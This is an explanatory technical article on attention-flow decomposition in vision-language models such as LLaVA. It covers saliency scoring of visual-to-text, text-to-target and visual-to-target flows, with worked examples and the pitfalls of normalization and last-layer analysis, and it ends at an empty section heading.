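# Attention-flow decomposition in vision-language models: tracing how image information reaches the answer

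## How an image reaches the answer position

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text and produces text. Given a photograph of a house and the question "What colour is the door?", it may answer "red". Inside the model, parts of the input exchange information through links. Attention-flow decomposition sorts these links into a few groups and measures each group. Researchers use the measurements to work out how information about the door's colour got from the photograph into the answer.

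### From photograph to tokens

Most vision-language models have three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model (*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The projector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the words together.

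LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in much of this research, is a simple case. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from CLIP (an encoder that learned to match images with captions), a two-layer projector and the language model Vicuna. The encoder turns a 336-by-336-pixel image into a 24-by-24 grid of patches, or 576 vectors (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). Each vector fills one position, or token, in the language model's input. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes these image tokens as "visual words" placed before the instruction, whose text tokens each hold a word or part of one.

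Unlike a word token, an image token matches no entry in the model's vocabulary, and it may carry information about more than its own patch. Inside the encoder, every patch can exchange information with every other patch in both directions, as Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. Information about the door's red color may therefore be in more tokens than the few dozen that cover the door. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* that information about position spreads this way. Simple classifiers could identify the order of the objects in a picture from patches of empty background.

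### What a layer does

The language model is a decoder-only transformer, a stack of layers that predicts text one token at a time. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers and the 13-billion version has 40. At every position the model keeps a vector, the hidden state, and each layer changes it in two steps. An attention step brings in material from other positions. A feed-forward layer, a small network that handles each position separately, then transforms what is there. Leaving out some rescaling, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write this as

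$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $a$ and $f$ are the outputs of the attention step and the feed-forward layer.

The plus signs mean that a hidden state is a running total to which each layer adds. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. So when information "moves" from one position to another, it is copied, and the information that the door is red can be present at several positions at once.

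The attention step works as follows. From each hidden state the model computes a query, a key and a value, three shorter vectors that come from multiplying the state by learned matrices. To update position $i$, it compares the query of $i$ with the key of every position $j$ and gets a score for each pair. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. These are the attention weights. The result for position $i$ is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For all positions at once, the formula from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, with the mask written in, is

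$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per position, $d_k$ is the dimension of each key, and $M$ is the mask, described below. If a position could attend to only three others, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax would give them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising one score lowers the other two weights, because the weights always sum to 1.

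Each layer runs this calculation several times in parallel, in units called heads. Each head has its own matrices, and therefore its own table of weights, and the layer adds up their outputs.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. The feed-forward layers process each position separately. If the answer "red" depends on the photograph, information about the colour must have passed through at least one attention link to reach the answer position. This is why people who trace image information start with attention.

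### The mask and the target position

A language model of this type learns to predict the next token, so no position may attend to a later one. The causal mask enforces this by adding minus infinity to the score of every later position, so softmax gives those positions a weight of exactly zero.

In LLaVA the image comes before the question, so the question tokens can attend to the image tokens but not the reverse. The image tokens therefore have the same hidden states whether the user asks about the door or the weather, and the model has to pick out the door at the positions after the image. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that most current models also put the image before the question.

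Image tokens can attend to text that comes before the image, as *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) notes. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that prompts about colour or shape change how strongly an object's image tokens express those attributes. Under a causal mask, this can happen only if the prompt comes before the image.

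The model predicts its answer at the target position, usually the last one in the prompt. It multiplies the final hidden state there by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, which gives a score for every possible next token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses LLaVA prompts in which the target position holds the colon at the end of "ASSISTANT:". The hidden state at that position starts as the vector for the colon, and after about 32 layers the model has to get the answer, such as "red", from it.

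The answer position is easiest to study when the reply is one word. When Liu and colleagues asked a partly trained LLaVA for the colour of a man's shirt, it replied, "The man is wearing a yellow shirt." When they added an instruction to use a single word or phrase, it replied, "Yellow." Without the instruction, the model predicts only "The" at the end of the prompt, and the colour comes several tokens later. With the instruction, it predicts the colour at the end of the prompt, so researchers can study one position and one probability.

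### Three flows and two routes

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, define three sets of links between image tokens, text tokens and the target position. In the door example they look like this:

| Flow | Which position attends | What it reads from | What could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-to-text | a text token, such as "door" | image tokens | the red of the door's patches |
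| Text-to-target | the target position | text tokens | red that "door" has already picked up, or just the fact that the question wants a colour |
| Visual-to-target | the target position | image tokens | the red of the door's patches |

The names refer to the direction in which information moves, which is opposite to the direction of attention. When the target position attends to an image token, information moves from the image token to the target position.

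The direction of flow is easy to confuse, partly because papers name it differently. *Rethinking Homogeneity of Vision and Text Tokens in Large Vision-and-Language Models* (Kuo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses "textual-to-visual" attention to mean that text tokens attend to image tokens, which is the same as visual-to-text flow. The order can also change within a paper. Zhang and colleagues put the reading position first in their formula for the causal mask but second, after the source, in their formula for blocking links. Anyone comparing two diagrams should check which way the arrows point before concluding that the results conflict.

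The flows combine into two routes. On the direct route, the target position reads the colour straight from the image tokens, using only the visual-to-target flow. On the text-mediated route, a text token first reads the colour from the image, and the target position then reads it from the text token in a later layer. The second step needs a later layer because, within a layer, every position reads the others as they stood at the end of the previous layer. Anything a text token reads from the image in the last layer therefore can't affect the answer.

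Information about an object's colour starts in the image tokens, and there is good evidence that it is readable there. Veikherman and colleagues took questions such as "What is the color of the car?" and translated each image token's hidden state into a ranking of vocabulary words. They checked whether the right colour ranked above the wrong ones across the object's patches. A classifier using these rankings distinguished present colours from absent ones with a score of 0.97 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.94 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the Qwen model, the evidence for colour rose sharply near the last layers. This may only mean that colour takes a word-like form late, since the method reads hidden states as words.

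Information in the image tokens can fail to reach the answer position. When the two models answered questions about colour, material or shape wrongly, the image tokens still held the evidence for the right answer in an estimated 84% of cases for LLaVA and 70% for Qwen, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61%. Most of these failures therefore arose after the encoder had processed the image.

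On the text-mediated route, the red would next show up in the question. In "What colour is the door?", the causal mask prevents the model from using "door" when it processes "colour", so at "colour" it cannot yet tell which object the question is about. "Door" and the question mark are better candidates. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) looked at the object's name in questions of the form "what color is the X" across ten models. At that word, the effect of colour information peaked four to eight layers earlier than the effect of spatial information, but the colour peaks were also smaller.

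The colour can reach the target position, the last step in the path, only in late layers. Cui and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL-7B rows of coloured squares and asked for the colour of the one beside a named square. They replaced the hidden state at the last position with the state from a run on a different picture and question. Doing this at layers up to 19 had no effect. In layers 20 to 22, the transplanted state carried over which square to look at, and the model named the colour of that square in the original picture. The transplanted state carried over the colour itself only from layer 23 onward. In the door example, the target position would then hold something like "the object in the middle" for several layers before it held any information about red.

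### Links outside the three flows

The three flows do not cover every attention link. *Finite Interaction Lens* (2026) tests Qwen3-VL-4B on inputs with 218 positions: four opening tokens, 196 image tokens, a marker that closes the image, and then the question. In each head, the causal mask allows 23,871 links among these positions, counting the link from each position to itself. Of these, 19,306 (about 81%) connect image tokens with image tokens, while 196 belong to the visual-to-target flow.

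Image-to-image links could carry the red from one patch to another before any other token attends to it. It is unclear how much these links matter. Kuo and colleagues trained models in which each image token attends only to itself inside the language model, and performance did not suffer, presumably because the encoder had already mixed the patches. A model can therefore learn to do without these links, but LLaVA, which has them, may still use them.

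Text-to-text links carry information between the words of the question, such as passing to "door" the information that the topic is colour. They can also relay image information. If "door" picks up the red from the image and the question mark copies it from "door", the text-mediated route has three steps instead of two.

System and special tokens, which include general instructions at the start, markers around the image, and role labels such as "ASSISTANT", are hard to classify. Salazar and colleagues leave them out of both the image and the text group. Yet Kim and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B the role label is one of the main recipients of image information. They asked the model for the main object in a picture, kept only the attention heads that mattered most, and let just three tokens receive image information: the final colon and two fragments of "ASSISTANT". The model kept 97.7%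 of its score for the right answer. The words of the question received almost no important image information.

Image information that passes through "ASSISTANT" on its way to the colon follows neither the direct nor the text-mediated route as Salazar and colleagues define them. The task was easy and involved no particular object to find, so the door question might behave differently. Even so, counting only three flows can miss this route completely. *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (2025) does group system tokens separately, and found that they received unusually large amounts of attention.

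### Models that keep the image outside the sequence

Some models, including Llama 3.2-Vision, keep image tokens out of the text sequence. Llama 3.2-Vision uses the Llama 3 design, which adds cross-attention layers after every fourth ordinary layer, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In these layers, the queries come from the language model and the keys and values come from the image encoder. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the encoder in the 11-billion-parameter version produces a 40-by-40 grid of patches.

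Both routes still exist, but the language model reads from the image only in those extra layers and never updates the image vectors. Image and text also no longer share a single total of attention, so the "share of attention on the image" is not comparable between LLaVA and Llama 3.2-Vision.

### Which route, and can attention tell?

The main question for the common design is which route carries the image information, and published answers disagree. Zhang and colleagues concluded from LLaVA models that image information moves into the question tokens and from there to the answer position. Neo and colleagues found signs that the answer position takes information directly from the image tokens when a model names an object. Salazar and colleagues found both routes within the same models, and the route used depended on the task, the kind of image and the format of the prompt.

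Attention weights alone can't establish how image information reaches the answer. They show how much of each value vector a head mixes in, but not what that vector contains. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separate from what it copies. If the target position puts a large weight on "door", the head could be copying the red of this particular door, or a guess about doors in general that the model would have made without the photograph. Researchers have tried to address this with saliency scores, which multiply each weight by a gradient, and with attention knockout, which blocks chosen links and checks whether the answer changes.

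## Dividing the attention matrix into three flows

For every prompt, each head in each layer produces an attention matrix, a square table with a row for each position that attends and a column for each position it can attend to. A LLaVA prompt of 640 tokens has 205,120 permitted links per head, and the 7-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, so there are too many links to inspect one by one. Researchers therefore give every link a saliency score, which estimates how much the answer depends on it, and add up the scores in three blocks of the table, one per flow.

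### The procedure

The steps below produce three numbers for each layer.

1. **Fix the token groups.** List the positions of the image tokens, the text tokens and the target position. In LLaVA-1.5 the system prompt takes up the first 35 positions and the image the next 576, according to Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*. The question comes after that, and the target position is the final colon.
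2. **Choose an answer token and a loss.** The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the chosen token. If "red" has a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22.
3. **Run the model forward** and keep every attention matrix. Fast attention software never stores these matrices, so this step needs a slower version.
4. **Run it backward** to get the gradient for each attention weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone rose. The model's parameters stay as they are.
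5. **Score each link** by multiplying its weight by its gradient and combining the heads. This leaves one matrix of scores per layer.
6. **Add up each block.** Text rows and image columns give the visual-to-text flow. The target row gives the other two: its text columns are the text-to-target flow and its image columns the visual-to-target flow.

### What the score measures

Most of this work takes its formula from *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study of text-only models:

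$$I_\ell = \left|\sum_h A_{h,\ell} \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,\ell}}\right|$$

Here $A_{h,\ell}$ is the attention matrix of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The entry $I_\ell(i,j)$ is the score for the flow of information from position $j$ to position $i$.

The weight alone leaves out what the value vector contains, and the gradient supplies some of that. A head's output at position $i$ is $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is the value vector from position $j$, so

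$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$$

This product is large when the value vector points in a direction that affects the loss, and close to zero when the vector contains nothing the answer depends on. The factor $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial o_i$ also accounts for later computation. If "door" receives information from a red patch in layer 10, the gradient for that link reflects how layers 11 to 32 use the updated representation of "door".

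The gradient isn't enough by itself either, since a link with almost no weight can have a large gradient and still contribute almost nothing. *VADER* (Xing, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for reducing hallucinations in video models, describes the product of weight and gradient as attention mass combined with first-order sensitivity.

The product also approximates an experiment. Suppose someone deleted a single link by setting its weight to zero. The first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight line around its current value, gives the change in loss as

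$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx -A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

If the product of a link's weight and its gradient is negative, deleting the link would raise the loss, so the link was supporting the answer. A positive product means the link was working against the answer.

The absolute value in the formula removes this distinction. A large visual-to-target score may mean that the image pushed the model towards "red", or that it pushed the model away from "red" and the question offset that effect.

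Scores from different heads can also cancel out, because the formula adds the heads before it takes the absolute value. If a link scores −0.6 in one head and +0.5 in another, the formula gives it 0.1. Taking the absolute value in each head first would give 1.1. Wang and colleagues tried both and found quite similar results, though only in a text model. VADER and *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops* both take the absolute value in each head first.

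The score remains an estimate, and it can be wrong in several ways:

- The gradient is a slope at the current weight, but deleting a link moves the weight all the way to zero. The loss may bend in between.
- The gradient holds the other weights fixed. Blocking a link before the softmax would make the remaining weights in that row grow, because they must still sum to one.
- Two links can carry the same information. If both "door" and the question mark hold the red, the model may manage without either one, and both can get low scores although it needs at least one of them.
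- The gradients shrink as the model becomes certain. For cross-entropy, the slope with respect to the answer token's own score is its probability minus one: −0.5 when the model is undecided at 0.5, and −0.001 when it is sure at 0.999. All the saliency scores shrink with it.

The last of these makes raw scores from different prompts hard to compare. A question that is easy for the model can have tiny flows everywhere, even if the answer depends entirely on the picture. Xing and colleagues therefore rescale each input's visual-to-text scores so that the layer with the lowest score gets 0 and the layer with the highest gets 1. This preserves the shape of the curve across layers but loses the absolute size of the scores.

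### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and a sequence of five tokens: a patch of red door, a patch of background, the word "door", a question mark, and the target position. A middle layer has a single head with attention matrix $A$ and gradient matrix $G$, whose rows and columns follow that order. Dots mark links that the causal mask forbids, which have zero weight and therefore zero score.

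$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1.0&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\0.6&0.4&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\0.3&0.1&0.6&\cdot&\cdot\\0.1&0.2&0.3&0.4&\cdot\\0.1&0.3&0.2&0.1&0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\-0.2&0.1&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\-1.5&0.5&-0.2&\cdot&\cdot\\-0.5&0.1&-0.4&0.1&\cdot\\-1.0&0.1&-3.0&-1.0&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

The visual-to-text flow is the block where the two text rows meet the two image columns. Its four products are −0.45, 0.05, −0.05 and 0.02, and their absolute values sum to 0.57. The other two flows come from the bottom row.

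| Flow | Weight × gradient for each link | Saliency | Raw attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-to-text | 0.3 × −1.5; 0.1 × 0.5; 0.1 × −0.5; 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Text-to-target | 0.2 × −3.0; 0.1 × −1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Visual-to-target | 0.1 × −1.0; 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

The visual-to-target flow is larger than the text-to-target flow when measured by raw attention, but smaller when measured by saliency. Most of the difference comes from the background patch. It gets 0.3 of the target position's attention, more than "door" gets, but its gradient is so small that it adds only 0.03 to the visual-to-target flow measured by saliency.

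The link from "door" to the target position has the largest single score, 0.60. The product is negative, so deleting the link would raise the loss by an estimated 0.60. A probability of 0.8 for "red" would then fall to about 0.44.

The remaining links (image to image, text to text, and the target position to itself) add up to another 0.60, so 30% of the saliency in this layer lies outside the three flows.

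The 0.70 concerns what the text tokens already held when the layer began. The target position can't yet read what "door" takes from the image in this layer, so the 0.57 and the 0.70 are not two halves of one transfer.

### From label words to image tokens

Wang and colleagues worked only with text. They wanted to explain in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt. One of their prompts gives a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", another review followed by "Sentiment: Negative", and then a new review that ends at "Sentiment:". The model has to supply the next word.

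They suspected that the label words, "Positive" and "Negative", served as collecting points. To test this they took the saliency formula, which builds on earlier methods for explaining image classifiers and for finding unimportant attention heads, and defined three averages:

- $S_{wp}$, for the flow from the text of the examples into the label words
- $S_{pq}$, for the flow from the label words to the target position, the last token of the prompt
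- $S_{ww}$, for all other links between words

They ran GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, on four text classification datasets, with 1,000 test inputs and one solved example per class. In the shallow layers, $S_{wp}$ was high and $S_{pq}$ was low. In the deep layers, $S_{pq}$ became the largest of the three. This pattern fits the idea that information first moves from the examples to the label words, and later from the label words to the target position.

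Wang and colleagues then tested the relay in other ways on GPT2-XL and the larger GPT-J. When they blocked attention from the label words to the preceding text in the first five layers, the models' predictions changed a lot. Blocking it in the last five layers, or blocking attention from randomly chosen other words, had little effect. For the later half of the relay, they compared the target position's attention to each label word with the label the model chose. In the deep layers, the match reached about 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This result is a correlation, so the evidence is weaker for the reading stage than for the gathering stage.

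The step to vision-language models is short. Image tokens take the place of the example text, and the words of the question take the place of the label words:

| Wang and colleagues | Vision-language model |
|---|---|
| $S_{wp}$, example text into label words | Visual-to-text flow |
| $S_{pq}$, label words to target | Text-to-target flow |
| Part of $S_{ww}$, example text straight to target | Visual-to-target flow |

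The match is loosest in the bottom row because Wang and colleagues never measured the direct route separately. They counted a link from the example text straight to the target position in $S_{ww}$, together with thousands of links unrelated to the answer. Determining whether image information reaches the answer directly or through the question requires a separate measure of the direct link.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the opposite choice in an early multimodal version, *NoteLLM-2*. They built a recommendation system for social media posts, in which a language model compresses a post's picture and text into a single vector. Their target is the position that holds this vector. The model predicts no answer word there, so they took the gradient of a contrastive loss, which is low when related posts have similar vectors and unrelated posts do not. $S_v$ measures the flow from the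 image to the target, $S_t$ the flow from the text to the target, and $S_o$ all other flow.

They averaged the scores over 10,000 posts. In models they had assembled from a separate language model and vision encoder, without multimodal pre-training, $S_v$ was low and $S_o$ high in the shallow layers. In deeper layers, $S_v$ rose and $S_o$ fell steeply. They concluded that the image first affects the text and only later reaches the final vector directly. But $S_o$ also includes text-to-text and image-to-image links, so a high value doesn't establish that information moved from the image to the text, which would require a separate visual-to-text score.

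By 2025 researchers had a general notation. *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* defines a score $S_{ab}$ for any pair of groups, so that $S_{vt}$ is visual-to-text, $S_{vv}$ image-to-image, and so on. As a sum, with the source group first, it reads

$$S_{ab} = \sum_{i \in b}\,\sum_{j \in a} I_\ell(i,j)$$

where $i$ is the reading position and $j$ the source. The paper itself divides by the number of links, and whether one sums or averages can change which flow comes out largest.

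That paper's formula reverses the indices. It puts $i$ in group $a$ and $j$ in group $b$, although the paper defines $I(i,j)$ as the flow from $j$ to $i$. Taken literally, its $S_{vt}$ covers links through which image tokens read from text tokens, and LLaVA's causal mask sets all of those links to zero. *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) has the same reversal in its formula for $S_{vt}$, but its published curves are not zero, so the code presumably has the right order. A visual-to-text flow of exactly zero in every layer probably means the indices are swapped.

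### Saliency beside raw attention

Using raw attention takes less compute because it needs no loss or backward pass, and some researchers still build flows from it. *The Ebb and Flow of Multimodal Focus* (2026) divides the sequence into image, question and answer tokens and uses plain attention weights to track how strongly the answer refers back to the question at each depth. These weights show where the model attends, but they are not a reliable measure of what the answer depends on.

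Saliency scores suggest that a model keeps using the image after its attention to the image has dropped. *From Redundancy to Relevance* (2024) found that image tokens receive less than 2% of the answer's attention after the third layer, about a tenth of the way through the model. *ClearSight* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) measured saliency in LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 examples from POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The visual-to-text flow mattered most in layers 8 to 15, even though the question's raw attention to the image in those layers was markedly lower than its attention to the system prompt or to itself.

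Both measurements can be right. A small attention weight on a patch that determines the answer gives a high score because the gradient is large. Yin and colleagues took the low attention as a sign that the model makes little use of the image. That may be true, but the weights alone don't establish it.

Conversely, Kim and colleagues systematically removed image tokens and found that many with high attention weights were unimportant for naming the main object. They suggest that some of these are attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention but contribute little specific content. A sink has low saliency if its value vector is short or irrelevant to the answer, because the gradient is then close to zero.

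*Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops* compares a correct word, "wallpaper", with an incorrect one, "blue", in Qwen2-VL-7B's description of a room. The attention maps for the two words looked much alike, but in the saliency maps, the links from earlier output words were strong for "wallpaper" and almost absent for "blue". This suggests that the gradient used in the saliency maps adds information that helps tell these two cases apart. It doesn't show that the weak links caused the mistake.

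Studies that use saliency instead of attention can still disagree. In *Lifting the Veil*, Yin and colleagues applied the same score to the same 7-billion-parameter model, with questions from A-OKVQA and Sci-VQA. The visual-to-text flow was well above the image-to-image flow in layers 1 to 3, but the image-to-image flow was larger in layers 8 to 16. They concluded that most visual information enters the question in the shallow layers, whereas *ClearSight* places this in the middle layers. The two papers used different questions and divided each flow by a different number. A statement like "image and text fuse in layer 10" therefore means little without the task and the exact formula.

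### Choices that change the result

**Answer options.** Suppose the prompt ends with "A. red, B. blue, C. green" and the model has to reply with a letter. If the options count as text, the text-to-target flow includes the work of finding the right letter, which the model must do however it got the colour. The flow can then look large even if the colour reached the target position directly from the image. Zhang and colleagues counted the options as part of the question in their work on LLaVA, but also analysed them separately in an appendix. It is safer to measure the options as a separate group and add them to another group later if needed, because their share can't be recovered from a combined total.

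**System and special tokens.** It matters whether these tokens come before or after the image. In LLaVA the system prompt comes first, so it can't hold any image information. Grouping it with the text adds to the text-to-target flow but adds nothing to the text-mediated route. The role label "ASSISTANT" comes after the image and, as Kim and colleagues found, can receive a lot of information from it. If the label is counted as text, this route is text-mediated. If it is counted as part of the target, the route is direct, and if it is left out, the analysis misses the route.

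When a model writes some reasoning before its answer, this text is neither question nor target. *Visual Thoughts* (2025) handles this by adding a group. It has LLaVA-1.5-7B put the image content into an intermediate form, a "visual thought", before reasoning about science questions, and gives the visual thought its own set of positions. The flow from the visual thought to the reasoning was much larger than the flow from the image tokens to the reasoning. A single group for all text would not have shown this difference. The boundaries between groups are easy to get wrong. For example, *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops* defines its earlier output tokens as everything after the image, which, as written, includes the user's question.

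When the reply is a full sentence such as "The door is red", the analyst has to choose the position that predicts "red". *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) avoids this choice by taking the highest vocabulary score at each output position, adding these scores, and computing the gradient of the total. This gives one map for the whole output, so "The" contributes to it as well as "red".

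The loss can be computed on the correct answer or on the model's own answer, which differ when the model is wrong. If the correct answer is "red" but the model answers "blue", a loss on "red" scores the links that affect the probability of the correct answer, while a loss on "blue" scores the links that contributed to the model's answer. Wang and colleagues use the task loss, which requires the correct label. Xing and colleagues use the model's own first predicted token, so their method also works when the correct answer is unknown.

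The gradient can be taken of the loss or of the answer token's logit, which is its score before the softmax. *GLIMPSE* (2025) uses the logit and keeps only the positive gradients, which mark links that raise the score. Unlike the loss, the logit doesn't flatten out as the token's probability nears one. But a link that raises the logits of "red" and "blue" equally also gets a positive gradient, even though it doesn't help the model choose between them.

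*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) also keeps only positive gradients, as marks of links that help the prediction, but describes them as gradients of a cross-entropy loss. A positive gradient of that loss means that more attention would make the answer less likely. Unless the code flips the sign, this rule would keep the harmful links and drop the helpful ones.

Papers differ in which layers they measure and whether they combine them. Wang and colleagues could see the shift from one flow to the other only because they plotted a curve over all layers. Xing and colleagues calculate the visual-to-text flow in every layer, then pick the five highest layers for each video and question, which are not necessarily adjacent. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* sums over a range of layers. A sum is convenient, but it loses the order of events, which the text-mediated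 route depends on.

### Why the last layer misses the text-mediated route

*Unveiling Modality Bias* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses only the last layer to compare a model's reliance on image and text, on the grounds that shallow layers gather information and deep layers use it to predict.

Image information that enters a text token in the last layer can no longer reach the target position, so it cannot affect the answer. The gradient for every visual-to-text link in that layer is therefore exactly zero, and so is the flow. This holds for any prompt and image, as long as the loss depends on a single target position.

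If we treated the layer in the worked example as the last one, we would set the first four rows of $G$ to zero. The visual-to-text flow would drop from 0.57 to 0, while the other two flows would stay at 0.70 and 0.13. The image's share of those two is 16%, which may understate how much the model relied on the image. The 0.70 may consist largely of information about the color red that "door" received from the image many layers earlier. The last-layer score counts that information as text because it records only the position the target reads from, not where the content came from.

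A plot of raw attention shows a visual-to-text flow in the last layer because the text tokens still put positive weights on the image tokens, but this flow cannot affect the answer.

The last layer can also be unusual in itself. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) traces sound and video through a multimodal model and looks for unusually large hidden states, which mark attention sinks. The system prompt had one by layer 15. The video tokens still had none at layer 30, but several appeared at layer 31.

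## Averaging over unequal numbers of image and text tokens

Each flow in the five-token example was a sum, but many papers divide that sum by some quantity before plotting it. In a real prompt, the divisor can determine which flow looks largest because the token groups differ so much in size.

### Three rules

With $S_{ab}$ again the summed score for the flow from group $a$ to group $b$, the three common rules are

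$$\text{total}=S_{ab},\qquad \text{per source token}=\frac{S_{ab}}{|a|},\qquad \text{per link}=\frac{S_{ab}}{|C_{ab}|}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the source group and $|C_{ab}|$ is the number of links from $a$ to $b$ that the causal mask allows.

In this example, a LLaVA-1.5 prompt has 576 image tokens, followed by 40 text tokens and then the target position. Each text token can attend to every image token, so the visual-to-text flow has 576 × 40 = 23,040 links. The average link scores below are invented.

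| Flow | Links | Per link | Per source token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-to-text | 23,040 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 23.04 |
| Visual-to-target | 576 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.76 |
| Text-to-target | 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.8 |

The same matrix of scores gives three different orders for the flows. When the scores are summed, visual-to-text is the largest flow and text-to-target the smallest. Averaging per link reverses that order. Dividing each sum by the number of source tokens puts visual-to-text first and visual-to-target last.

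The total comes closest to measuring the effect of blocking the whole flow. Adding up the signed products would estimate the change in loss from deleting every link in the block. Adding up their absolute values gives an upper limit on that estimate, since helpful and harmful links no longer cancel. Without cancellation, noise also builds up in large blocks. A meaningless score of 0.0001 on each of the 23,040 visual-to-text links adds 2.3 to the total, nearly three times the whole text-to-target flow in the table.

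A per-link average can hide an important link, because most patches in a photograph are irrelevant to the question. If one patch of the door sends 0.5 to the word "door" and the other 575 patches send nothing, the average over all 576 links is below 0.001, even though the answer may depend on that one patch.

Averages also depend on image resolution. A later version of LLaVA represents a 672-by-672 image with 2,304 tokens, four times as many as the earlier version uses. If the image's total influence were the same in both versions, both averages would be a quarter as large in the later one.

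Averages are still useful when the goal is to speed up a model by deleting image tokens. Each token adds computation, so the relevant quantity is the contribution per token. The total is the better starting point for measuring how much an answer draws on the image.

### How far the rule can change a verdict

Lin and colleagues tried different rules on the same model and data. They used MiniCPM-V 2.6, a vision-language model they had fine-tuned to detect misinformation in posts with a picture and a caption. For each post, they compared the last-layer flow to the target position from the image and from the text, and called the post balanced if the two shares differed by less than 0.25. The table gives the percentage of posts they classified as relying on the image, balanced, or relying on the text.

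| Rule | Fakeddit (posts from Reddit) | MMFakeBench (synthetic posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 13 / 52 / 35 | 4 / 67 / 29 |
| Average per token | 0 / 1 / 99 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Largest single score | 9 / 23 / 68 | 3 / 33 / 64 |

Averaging over unequal token counts explains much of the jump to 99%. Lin and colleagues give 64 image tokens and fewer than ten text tokens as typical. With 64 image tokens and 10 text tokens, a post with equal image and text totals gets a text share of 86% after averaging, so it counts as text-reliant. The post would need an image total almost four times its text total to count as balanced.

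Lin and colleagues called the averaged results highly unreasonable and kept the total. Human annotators judged most posts to be balanced (75% in a sample from Fakeddit and 74% in one from MMFakeBench), which gives the total some support. But the annotators judged which part of a post would let a person reach a verdict, which may differ from what the model used. Lin and colleagues had also tuned the 0.25 threshold for totals, which puts the other two rules at a disadvantage.

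The same problem affects raw attention. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B over 1,000 pairs of images and prompts. After layer 2, the system prompt received 85% of the output tokens' attention, and each of its tokens received 472 times as much as an image token. Because there were 35 system tokens and 576 image tokens, the system prompt's total was about 29 times the image's. The image gets little attention by either measure, but the per-token ratio makes the gap look much larger. Some researchers build an index of text dominance on per-token attention, which makes the gap look larger in the same way.

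Summing instead of averaging doesn't solve the problem if the quantity summed is the attention score before the softmax. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Look on Demand*, averaged these scores in Qwen3-VL-8B and found them about 2.5 times as high for text tokens as for image tokens. To rule out an effect of token numbers, they also summed the scores, and the total was still lower for the image. But neither figure measures attention. Adding 10 to every score in a row leaves all the attention weights unchanged but changes a ratio of 2.5 to 1 into 12.5 to 11. And if 576 image tokens each scored 1 and 40 text tokens each scored 2.5, the image would still receive 76% of the attention.

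### "Lifting the Veil": dividing by the number of image tokens

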